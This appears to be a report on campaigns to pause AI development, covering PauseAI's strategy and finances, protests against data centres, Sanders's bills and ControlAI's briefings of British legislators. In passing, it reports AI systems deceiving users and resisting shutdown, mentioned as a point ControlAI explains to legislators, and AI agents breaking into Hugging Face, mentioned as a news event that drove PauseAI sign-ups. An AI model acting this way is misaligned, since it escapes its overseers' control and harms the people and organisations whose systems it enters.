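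The people who rang about sugar thought their own jobs were at stake. Da Rui and Fournes recognise that many people may instead see AI safety as a cause to take up for others, such as future generations, and that such movements have usually grown less than those whose members defend their own interests. They expect this to change as people realise they are in danger themselves.

### The research behind the plan

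Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles, and stalls if one role is missing or crowds out the others. The *citizen* makes the cause look normal and respectable. The *rebel* forces it onto the public agenda through defiance. The *change agent* educates and organises the majority, and the *reformer* works inside institutions to turn demands into policy. PauseAI considers itself a change agent. It counts ControlAI and MIRI as reformers, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton as citizens. PauseAI says it holds protests to show how many serious people care, though the protests often lead people to take it for a rebel.

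Moyer's scheme explains why PauseAI leaves the drafting of treaties to others, but it doesn't show that the plan will work. Da Rui and Fournes themselves call it a practitioner's heuristic. If Moyer was right, PauseAI also needs rebels to do work that it publicly disapproves of. Da Rui and Fournes accept that radicals can widen the range of ideas people will discuss, but refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics might damage the cause. In October 2026 Fournes called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that AI companies would use it to dismiss campaigners as criminals, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report. PauseAI has long held this position. In ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), one of its leaders hoped to be "the moderate base" for other organisations.

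The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress the authorities by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Respectable marchers show worthiness, a common slogan shows unity, and people who turn out in the rain show commitment. PauseAI uses this idea to answer the complaint that a flood of clumsy letters would persuade nobody. In its view, experts supply the arguments, so the letters only have to show that many voters care enough to write.

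This seems to carry over well to AI, since politicians need votes whatever the subject. But it is hard to increase all four qualities at once. Da Rui and Fournes say that a letter impresses politicians because the sender has taken the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised message in less than a minute. This should increase the numbers but removes most of the effort that showed commitment. Marching with other groups similarly brings in more people but makes them less united.

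PauseAI concludes from research on how people join movements that it should recruit through friends and make sure newcomers find friends in the movement. Doug McAdam studied Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in which volunteers, most of them white students from the North, went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in the first days. McAdam found that the applicants who went and those who withdrew both believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising. David Snow and colleagues had earlier found that people mostly join movements through someone they already know.

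McAdam's study is better evidence about how to keep volunteers than about how to find them. Everyone in it had already applied to volunteer, so it is of little use for learning how to reach people who have never thought about AI. The applicants also faced very different risks from people who march past Google's offices. Most marchers give up an afternoon and perhaps risk some embarrassment at work, though friends may still help them cope with that.

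News also seems able to recruit people, judging by PauseAI's own figures. In June 2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, or roughly 50 a week. Formosa Deportiva reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. New friendships with PauseAI members are unlikely to explain such a large increase in one week.

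One volunteer's story suggests how friendship and news can together draw someone into the movement. He was a software developer who had learned about AGI from podcasts. A recorded talk from PauseAI's first conference persuaded him to join its online community, and at the second, in Brussels, he met other worried people in person for the first time. He then quit his job to volunteer full time.

Damon Centola's research on *complex contagion* may explain how support for a pause would spread. News can spread through casual acquaintances because people need to hear it only once, but a costly or controversial act spreads when people see several others they trust doing it. Centola tested this in online health communities, where people were more likely to take up a new behaviour if several of their contacts already had. Demanding a pause in front of sceptical colleagues probably spreads in the same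 way. If so, PauseAI should build dense groups in a few places, but it has thousands of supporters across 17 countries, many of whom may not know anyone else who has joined.

### How the federation works

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat service Discord. For a while about twenty people led it, with different ones at each meeting. Since December 2025 it has had a small paid executive team under Fournes, a board, and an advisory council of senior volunteers. National chapters form a federation and run their own campaigns. They all adopt the same core values, public positions and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. Da Rui and Fournes compare the federation to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms.

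The global organisation controls chapters mainly through the PauseAI name, which they use under a licence it can revoke. A chapter that became partisan or approved of violence would have to call itself something else. PauseAI also wants to own the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, but had not finished arranging this by June 2026. Until it does, an expelled chapter could keep its audience. Chapters also have to pass important press requests to the global communications director.

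PauseAI expects to grow by having organisers train other organisers, a method that Ella Baker used in the American civil rights movement. In Germany, when a possible leader appears in a new city, a full-time volunteer travels there to help with flyers and run a first event. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups. The national chapter supplies topics for meetings and tries to keep the group stable if its leader has to leave. If enough groups produce leaders who start more groups, growth will speed up.

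In the early years, chapters sometimes collapsed because one or two people got busy or moved away. The method also depends on people who can afford to work for little or nothing. For 2026, PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month.

Activoice, a tool supporters use to email politicians, is the part of the system that PauseAI can measure most easily. Each chapter chooses its own list of politicians. Before Activoice, PauseAI could not count how many people took part in a campaign.

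### What PauseAI has done, and with what money

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence had won far more support than a similar statement from PauseAI. Fournes put this down mainly to money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and June 2026, while Fournes puts the institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million. He added that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position. That deprives PauseAI of some of the worthiness it hopes to display.

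PauseAI itself reports the figures for its political work, and most measure activities rather than results. The German chapter says it has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for limits on AI. A campaign around an AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and started ten local groups in about six months.

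In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter from 63 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK suggests the letter helped, and the timing fits, but the institute may have obtained access for other reasons. PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, held in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches.

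Eight of the European Parliament's 720 members attended the conference in February 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, spoke there. Da Rui and Fournes say the event led him to suggest extending a European code of practice to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a milder suggestion, that the code could cover models companies use internally. Both measures would be worthwhile, though only the restriction on development would resemble a pause.

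The size of the marches is easier to check because journalists attended them. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's present harms, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that attendance peaked at 300. PauseAI UK organised another London march in November, and Yeni Şafak reported that "hundreds" of people took part.

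| Protest | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First PauseAI protest, May 2023 | A handful | da Rui and Fournes |
| London, May 2024 | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
| London, November 2026 | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

PauseAI UK says its protests roughly double in size every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 would grow to about 3,200 in two years, 10,600 in three, and a million in nearly seven. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass within two or three years, so they probably need a sudden event to bring people in, unless a few thousand marchers would be enough.

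The trend is also uncertain. PauseAI UK says that Pull the Plug supplied half the marchers in February, so PauseAI UK itself brought only about 150. Extrapolating the trend gives about 700 people in November, but "hundreds" could mean 700 or no growth.

In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. They asked for $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two annual conferences going. With about $1 million a year they would hire more staff and develop chapters in Asia, and with $3.5 million they could also run paid campaigns. Soon afterwards Fournes announced a donation that should keep PauseAI funded until roughly December. He said PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. The Australian chapter says it could continue without the global organisation.

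PauseAI did not close in October. Fournes was still speaking as its chief executive that month, and the British march took place in November. But the march is weak evidence about the global organisation's finances, because the British chapter now has to raise its own money. PauseAI UK reported in 2026 that it had enough money for about three months and had raised around £13,000 in the previous two. Donations at that rate would cover just over three-quarters of its running costs, which are about £100,000 a year. New volunteers may make the shortage worse at first, since da Rui and Fournes said people were already arriving faster than the federation could take them in.

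### PauseAI US and Evitable

Holly Elmore began working for a pause as an individual organiser. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalls that she could leave her previous job because people gave her about $400 to $10,000 each, and she also received a grant. Her organisation, PauseAI US, gained its own tax-exempt status in December 2024. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, Elmore (2024) asked for donations after an important funder unexpectedly gave PauseAI US nothing in the funder's main round.

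PauseAI US has three employees, including Elmore, and works with the federation only informally. One employee said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. PauseAI US reports that it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers, and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. If all those messages had gone to the House of Representatives, its 435 members would have received an average of about eleven each. That is not much pressure, though a few offices would notice if volunteers concentrated on them.

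The federation's charter doesn't apply to PauseAI US, so the global organisation has little control over how people use its name in the country that matters most. One critic of Elmore's attacks on other safety advocates refuses to donate to either organisation while they share a name. Another commenter thought that each organisation's actions would affect the other's reputation despite any disclaimer.

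David Krueger's Evitable does similar work but belongs to neither organisation. Krueger spoke at PauseAI's first conference, in London in June 2025, so the groups are on friendly terms. If PauseAI ran out of money, Evitable could continue the work, but it is harder to show politicians a single large group when there are several small ones.

### Does public opinion have any leverage?

Some people who would welcome a pause doubt that voters can do much to achieve one. The commenter from CeSIA thought that anyone in contact with the White House probably had much more influence than a mass movement. The commenter cited the American government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, as a counterexample to PauseAI's theory, because no visible group of voters had demanded it. Human cloning also fits that theory poorly. Da Rui and Fournes say that countries reached a moratorium on it without a strong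 body of voters behind them, and Grace says that they held back without even a formal agreement.

Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. But a lasting international pause would hurt a powerful industry and make governments give up an advantage over their rivals, so he thinks politicians would need much more pushing than they did over cloning. He also argued that one president can lift another's ban overnight. This is a good argument that a pause would need public support to last, but it is less convincing about how a pause would begin, since the ban on Fable required only a few officials.

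The CeSIA commenter also suggested that surveys can already show politicians what the public thinks. Surveys are much cheaper than a movement, and legislators and candidates may take them seriously. But most surveys measure how many people would like a pause, not how many would change their vote over it. PauseAI's letters and meetings are better evidence of that if enough people take part.

A few volunteers may be enough to get a politician's attention when hardly anyone else is asking for it. In Tasmania, a single volunteer's letter led a member of Parliament to offer a meeting. Winning a vote against the industry's lobbyists would be much harder, and PauseAI has not yet shown that it can.

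### Would the movement keep its purpose?

A movement against dangerous AI could easily become one against all AI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The Australian chapter tries to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. Elsewhere, PauseAI deliberately starts with other concerns. One campaign's slogan is "AI is not just coming for your job", and the British chapter describes unemployment and killer robots as stepping stones to the larger danger.

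The London march in February tested whether people take the next step. Transformer reported that the marchers included illustrators angry that AI companies had used their work, people worried about data centres, and a musician who wanted AI licensed for legitimate uses only. Da Rui and Fournes say that participants who came because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. Someone who was there denied this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

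The same participant complained that a speaker from PauseAI had not mentioned extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk, so the complaint probably concerns one speech. But Pull the Plug does have different aims from PauseAI. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to its own London march on 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug objects to surveillance, misinformation and data centres, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation.

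PauseAI UK regards its name as a safeguard against drift, because an organisation called PauseAI can't easily stop asking for a pause. PauseAI also watches for warning signs, such as journalists calling it Luddite or supporters describing themselves as opponents of technology. It promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence, which matters because the suspect in one attack had used its Discord server.

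These precautions do more to keep the official demand intact than to control why people support it. If half the members care mainly about jobs or copyright, a government could satisfy them with unemployment benefits or payments to artists, and the pause would lose their support. The CeSIA commenter replied that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, and it is better to have one that cares about catastrophes. This is probably true, but PauseAI might not lead that movement.

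Another commenter passed on a warning about co-option from a private group chat. A movement builds political will, and more skilful players then use it for their own purposes. AI companies might turn public fear into rules that protect them from competition, such as licences that only large firms can afford. Or the United States might stop while China continued. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways but which critics say ended up serving them.

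Others replied that the example would count against any attempt at regulation, with or without a movement, and that even badly designed rules might slow the race more than no rules would. The commenter who raised the problem agreed that it was not a good reason to give up, but thought quiet negotiation might be harder for outsiders to hijack than a public campaign. Da Rui took the danger seriously, but argued that a clear demand makes tampering easier to notice and that PauseAI can teach its members to expect tricks from the industry.

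One small example of such vigilance began when an Australian volunteer suggested writing ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. When a chapter representative raised the idea at an international meeting, someone with climate campaigning experience warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham consortium to look responsible.

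PauseAI's members would notice if a politician offered them job training instead of a pause, but they might not notice if a treaty paused only training runs larger than any company was planning. PauseAI leaves such details to organisations like MIRI and ControlAI, so it depends on their experts to spot a fake pause and on its own members to listen to them.

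## Who opposes AI development for reasons other than extinction?

The largest campaigns against the AI industry in the United States have little to do with superintelligence. They oppose data centres, warehouses of computers that train AI models, run them for customers or do ordinary work such as storing files. By mid-2026, 843 groups opposed data centres, with at least one in every state except Hawaii, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). By comparison, PauseAI US has founded just over 50 local groups. On one weekend in July, opponents of data centres staged 142 protests in 42 states.

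People who fight a data centre may have no opinion on whether AI will escape human control. They could still delay AI development, because every frontier model needs an enormous amount of computing equipment, which has to be housed in data centres.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A utility that gains a huge customer has to build new power lines and may recover the cost from everybody's bills. "It doesn't go to the developer," resident Lorraine McAvoy complained in remarks that Fortune (2026) reprinted. Tom's Hardware blames a data centre for a 76% rise in residents' electricity bills in Virginia. The state later made companies pay for transmission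 lines that only they need.

Water use causes similar anger. One project used 29 million gallons in fifteen months, and its neighbours found out only when their water pressure fell. That is about as much as 200 American households would use in the same period, which is very little for a state but a lot for a small town's pipes. Some companies now generate their own electricity, often by burning gas, which reduces demand on the grid but pollutes the air. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 ran 59 gas turbines without permits, releasing thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi.

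Opponents of data centres rely mainly on planning rules. A developer needs building permits and land zoned for the purpose, so residents press local officials to refuse one or the other. They also ask for a *moratorium*, a temporary ban on all new projects, sometimes before any developer has applied. Developers have begun to sue. Hill County in Texas passed a one-year ban on data centres in its rural areas but rescinded it after a lawsuit, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

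Developers find it harder to sue states than counties over data-centre bans, because their main argument is that local officials lack the power to impose them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, has paused construction of around 1,800 data centres until auditors can assess their effects on communities, water and the grid. A statewide ban in Maine failed by one vote in the state's House. Legislators across the country filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered a moratorium.

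In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower count of about 33 out of 45. They may have counted different measures, but on either count most of the measures passed.

### How much have they stopped?

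Nearly all the national figures come from Data Center Watch, which Gizmodo (2026) describes as a project of 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems by attacking them. Data Center Watch publishes a newsletter on the political risks to data centres and sells detailed reports, including *Q2 2025 Update* (2025), which costs $2,500. Selling warnings gives it some reason to make the risks look large, but many of its customers probably know the projects well and would notice gross errors.

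| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) calls the surge at the start of the year "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". The next quarter makes this doubtful, since the value fell by almost half and the number of groups hardly rose. The totals were also uneven before 2026, with $98 billion of the $156 billion in 2025 coming from April to June. An average project in early 2026 was worth about $1.7 billion, so a few large ones can change a quarter's total. The number of groups can also rise when researchers find some that already existed.

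The phrase "blocked or delayed" covers very different results. The free summary for early 2026 defines neither word, and Data Center Watch sells the project-level data separately. Its first report gave separate totals, with $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion. Developers also run short of money and electricity, so it is hard to know how many of these projects would have gone ahead on schedule without opposition.

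### Does a blocked site slow frontier training?

A developer that loses one site can often build on another, perhaps in a county with weaker rules or fewer neighbours. Moving takes time and money, but it may not delay the next frontier model, because companies choose how to divide their computers between training models and serving customers.

Local opposition to data centres would probably hurt chatbot users before it slowed research on the next model. Suppose a company plans ten data centres of equal size, two for training and eight for customers, and opponents stop three. The company can keep two for training and serve its customers with the other five. Customers would pay more or wait longer, but the model would arrive on time. The company couldn't do this indefinitely, because customers' payments help to fund the training.

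The largest training runs need many chips with fast connections between them, so losing one giant data center could delay a model more than losing a dozen small ones. For someone who wants to slow frontier AI, the number of blocked projects therefore matters less than which ones were meant for training. Data Center Watch's totals don't separate training sites from other data centers.

So far the industry has kept growing. S&P Global expected data centres to draw 82.3 gigawatts from American utilities in 2026, 28% more than the year before. The largest technology companies planned to spend a record $725 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Growth might have been faster without opposition, but such a slowdown would be hard to detect from outside.

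Local bans would have more effect if enough of them left developers with nowhere suitable to build. A pause across Texas would remove far more alternative sites than one in Hill County. But even a national moratorium could send construction abroad, and computers already running in the United States would keep training models.

### Sanders's two bills

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, has taken up both the local complaints and the fear of extinction. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to stop data centre construction. In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause the training of advanced models.

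| | Data centre moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Training advanced models during a pause; superintelligence permanently |
| What it covers | Sites that develop or run AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment | For the pause, systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| What would end it | New laws on AI safety, jobs, wealth and data centres, one of which must expressly end the moratorium | For the pause, a fully staffed federal department with safety rules in place |
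| Existing models | Companies could go on training and running them | Companies could run models already released, but not modify them |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with warnings about extinction and quotes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but most of its conditions for restarting construction address other concerns. The government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and local communities could reject them. The bill would also forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would discourage companies from building abroad.

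Those conditions don't closely match the concerns of someone who mainly fears superintelligence. Congress might keep the moratorium because a data centre lacked union jobs, or end it even though nobody knew how to control a superhuman machine. Companies could also train ever more capable models on the computers they already had by using better algorithms. But the moratorium would cap the supply of computing power in the country that trains many of the leading models, which could slow progress at the frontier considerably after a few years.

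The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the superintelligence bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers until the new department was ready. The bill would not stop anyone from building a data centre for other purposes, so it offers little to residents who object to the noise. Casar has tried to reassure people who like the existing products, saying "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

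The sponsors also narrowed their definition before introducing the bill. The early summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the new definition covers an AI that exceeds people across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only equals people would no longer meet the first part. Courts would still have to decide what counts as "most domains", and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

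Neither bill has come close to passing. The Associated Press considered the moratorium unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, WRTV, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, giving it ten supporters among 435 representatives (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The superintelligence bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) was still in committee after the November elections.

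Democrats won both chambers in those elections. In December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, and he plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January 2027 (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). His declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). A Democratic majority could give the bill a hearing, but many Democrats have not endorsed it. President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

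### Conservatives against data centres

Several prominent Republicans questioned the spread of data centres before Sanders did, according to Mother Jones (2026). They included Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia. In December 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, hosted a segment called "Data Centers Are Devouring Public Land" on his podcast, *War Room*. Bannon also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

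Democrats sponsored many of the state bills, but Republicans introduced the one in Oklahoma, and Georgia's had sponsors from both parties. Conservatives can oppose a data centre without opposing business in general. They may resent a technology company for buying up the land next to their farm or making their household pay for its power lines. Trump, however, said communities that refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Tom's Hardware.

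In early 2026, Hawley joined the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal in proposing to protect customers from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. This would address one of the most common local complaints. Companies could still build data centres and train any model in them if they paid for their own electricity, and those with billions to spend on a frontier model might well consider that worth the cost.

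### Workers and artists

Workers and artists usually oppose AI's effects on their own jobs. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. It found that unions and professional groups often act before any harm occurs, to protect labour standards or the ethics of their profession. Individuals more often complain or sue afterwards, for example when an AI system copies their work.

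Some of these campaigns succeeded. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract, and the company gave up the contract. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their school grades. Both groups could name the decision they wanted reversed and the people able to reverse it. Neither victory slowed the development of more powerful AI, because Google and the government could abandon one use and keep the technology.

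Pi and colleagues found that campaigners' successes were often partial or reversible. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to complain or offered small concessions to gain time. Campaigners did better when the harm was tangible, when they had allies and publicity, and when the institution had an acceptable alternative. The researchers chose well-documented, prominent cases, so their study is better for explaining how such disputes unfold than for estimating how often campaigners win.

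AI companies have no obvious alternative to training, but they can pay for the material they use. If a court or legislature made them buy licences from every artist, training would cost more and some models might be delayed. The richest companies could probably afford the licences, so frontier training would continue even after artists had won what many of them asked for.

Not every artist wants payment, however. Transformer reported on an illustrator at the London march in February 2026 who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Payment might satisfy that complaint, but licence fees could not address her friend's worry that people would one day no longer need to make art at all.

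Labour is divided too. Sanders's moratorium bill would require policies to prevent AI from taking people's jobs, but it would also require new data centres to create union jobs. An office worker who fears replacement has good reason to want construction stopped, while an electrician might prefer that it restart under a union contract.

### Pull the Plug

Pull the Plug has tried to unite these people with those who fear extinction. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films, started it in Britain at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding *citizens' assemblies* to decide how AI should develop. Such an assembly is usually a group of residents chosen by lot who hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations.

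Most citizens' assemblies can only advise. A binding one is a much larger demand, because Parliament would give up some of its power and the government would have to carry out the assembly's decisions. Transformer notes that movements on climate and economics have often called for assemblies, with little success. An assembly might also vote to continue developing AI, or choose copyright payments and cleaner data centres over a pause. People who trust the public more than the companies can accept that risk, but those who think continued development will probably kill everyone have less reason to leave the decision to a vote.

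The demand lets people work together without first agreeing on what is wrong with AI. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the argument between people worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe, and that campaigners did not have to choose. Global Action Plan, a British environmental organisation, backed the February march and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres the same weekend.

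### Should the campaigns join forces?

Organisers who want an alliance argue that the movement needs more people. Its marches still draw only hundreds, so it needs supporters such as illustrators. Lurken thinks the two sides must unite to have any effect. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the February marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the march would look "tiny compared to what comes next".

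Local opponents would also bring urgency. Someone who will soon live next to a data centre has a hearing to attend and a particular official to persuade, whereas a campaigner against superintelligence has to persuade people about a machine that does not exist. If Pi and colleagues are right that tangible harm helps campaigners win, electricity bills may persuade a politician who would ignore a forecast of extinction. Research seen by Transformer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggests that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People who oppose AI for different reasons could therefore vote for the same halt.

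Many PauseAI supporters dislike the label "anti-AI", and one complained to Transformer that it usually came from lobbyists for technology companies. Their dislike points to one drawback of an alliance. If PauseAI marches under banners that condemn every use of AI, people will find it harder to believe that it wants medical AI. AI companies can then answer the weakest complaint on the march and ignore the rest.

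Landes also argues that voters on the ballot measures were worried mainly about bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so a vote against a server farm was a decision about permits and costs. On this view, a politician who cites such a vote as support for banning superintelligence is claiming a mandate that the voters did not give. Sanders came close to doing this in his December speech, when he called the election results "an unmistakable message" and used them to argue that Congress should stand up to the AI companies.

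An alliance could also tie the demand for a pause to one political party. Sanders and Casar said their superintelligence bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the same measures on "day 1". Making the bill a Democratic priority improves the chance of a vote in 2027, but it may make Republicans who dislike data centres less willing to support a pause. The AI bills with sponsors from both parties would restrict developers much less. The AI Kill Switch Act would make them keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits.

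The most serious objection is that companies can buy off local opponents while training continues. The White House has obtained voluntary promises from companies on power supply, infrastructure costs and community investment, under what it calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Meta has agreed to take seven gigawatts of power from the utility Entergy for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Entergy claims that Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. A resident who cared only about bills might then support the project, and people who fear superintelligence would lose an ally while the data centre still got built.

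Companies may find it difficult to buy off every opponent, though. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to Fortune, so a company can't win over the rest by paying for one town's power lines. The figure doesn't prove that the other 92% have less selfish motives, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre, and many opponents may fear that their town will be next. Concessions can also cause new complaints, as gas turbines do when a company builds its own power supply.

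Campaigners might protect themselves by demanding a single law that, like Sanders's moratorium, lets construction resume only after both electricity bills and safety have been addressed. Local opponents would then have to wait for safety rules, and people afraid of superintelligence would have to care about electricity prices. But legislators can split such a package, and Hawley and Blumenthal have already proposed protecting customers from higher bills without a pause.

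## How do campaigners try to persuade governments from the inside?

ControlAI's staff visit legislators, tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask them to take a public position. The group doesn't hold demonstrations or look for allies among people who fight data centres. Describing its American work, it says that it doesn't support policies that fail to address the extinction risk from superintelligence, such as data centre moratoriums.

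ControlAI is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up led by Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded the research collective EleutherAI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the United States. At first the group was better known for publicity. It hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI safety summit, according to Transformer.

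ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. They then approach everyone with a part in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and try to convince each to take a stance. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on AI that can hack or automate AI research, and licences for advanced AI. Before running a system, a company would have to show that the system won't use a forbidden capability. ControlAI hopes that individual countries will pass such laws and then press others to join a treaty, which it outlines in a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. Anyone may follow the two steps without asking ControlAI.

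Miotti rejects demands milder than a ban. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, Miotti answered in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower path to superintelligence would do nothing about the danger of extinction. That claim is too strong, since a slower path would at least give ControlAI more time to reach legislators.

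### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, describes the method as a funnel. Staff contact legislators, brief them, ask them to sign a statement, encourage them to speak publicly, and finally help them to act in Parliament. ControlAI began this in Britain in late 2024 without a single contact in Parliament.

The fullest account is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who leads the British work. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to legislators in person. Of these briefings, 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two people from ControlAI usually attended.

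One campaigner found many legislators surprised that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. A legislator stopped her halfway through a meeting and complained, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now explains earlier in the meeting what a single legislator can do. How the meetings went depended less on party than she had expected, and more on things like whether the legislator had studied computer science or had a child working in technology. She also learned to accept a coffee even when the queue is long, because people distrust a visitor who recites her points and leaves.

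ControlAI wants signatures to be public because politicians watch one another. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest, since early signatories couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. From ten to about 45, the number of signatures rose with the number of briefings. After that, supporters began to introduce their colleagues to ControlAI, and each signature took less work.

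The published figures support part of this account. In the first three months, more than one in three of the legislators ControlAI briefed signed the statement. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5%, according to lgonza, who excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings held by then would have produced about 78 signatures, but the statement had 125. More than a third of the signatories therefore seem to have signed without a briefing, as one would expect if support was spreading between colleagues.

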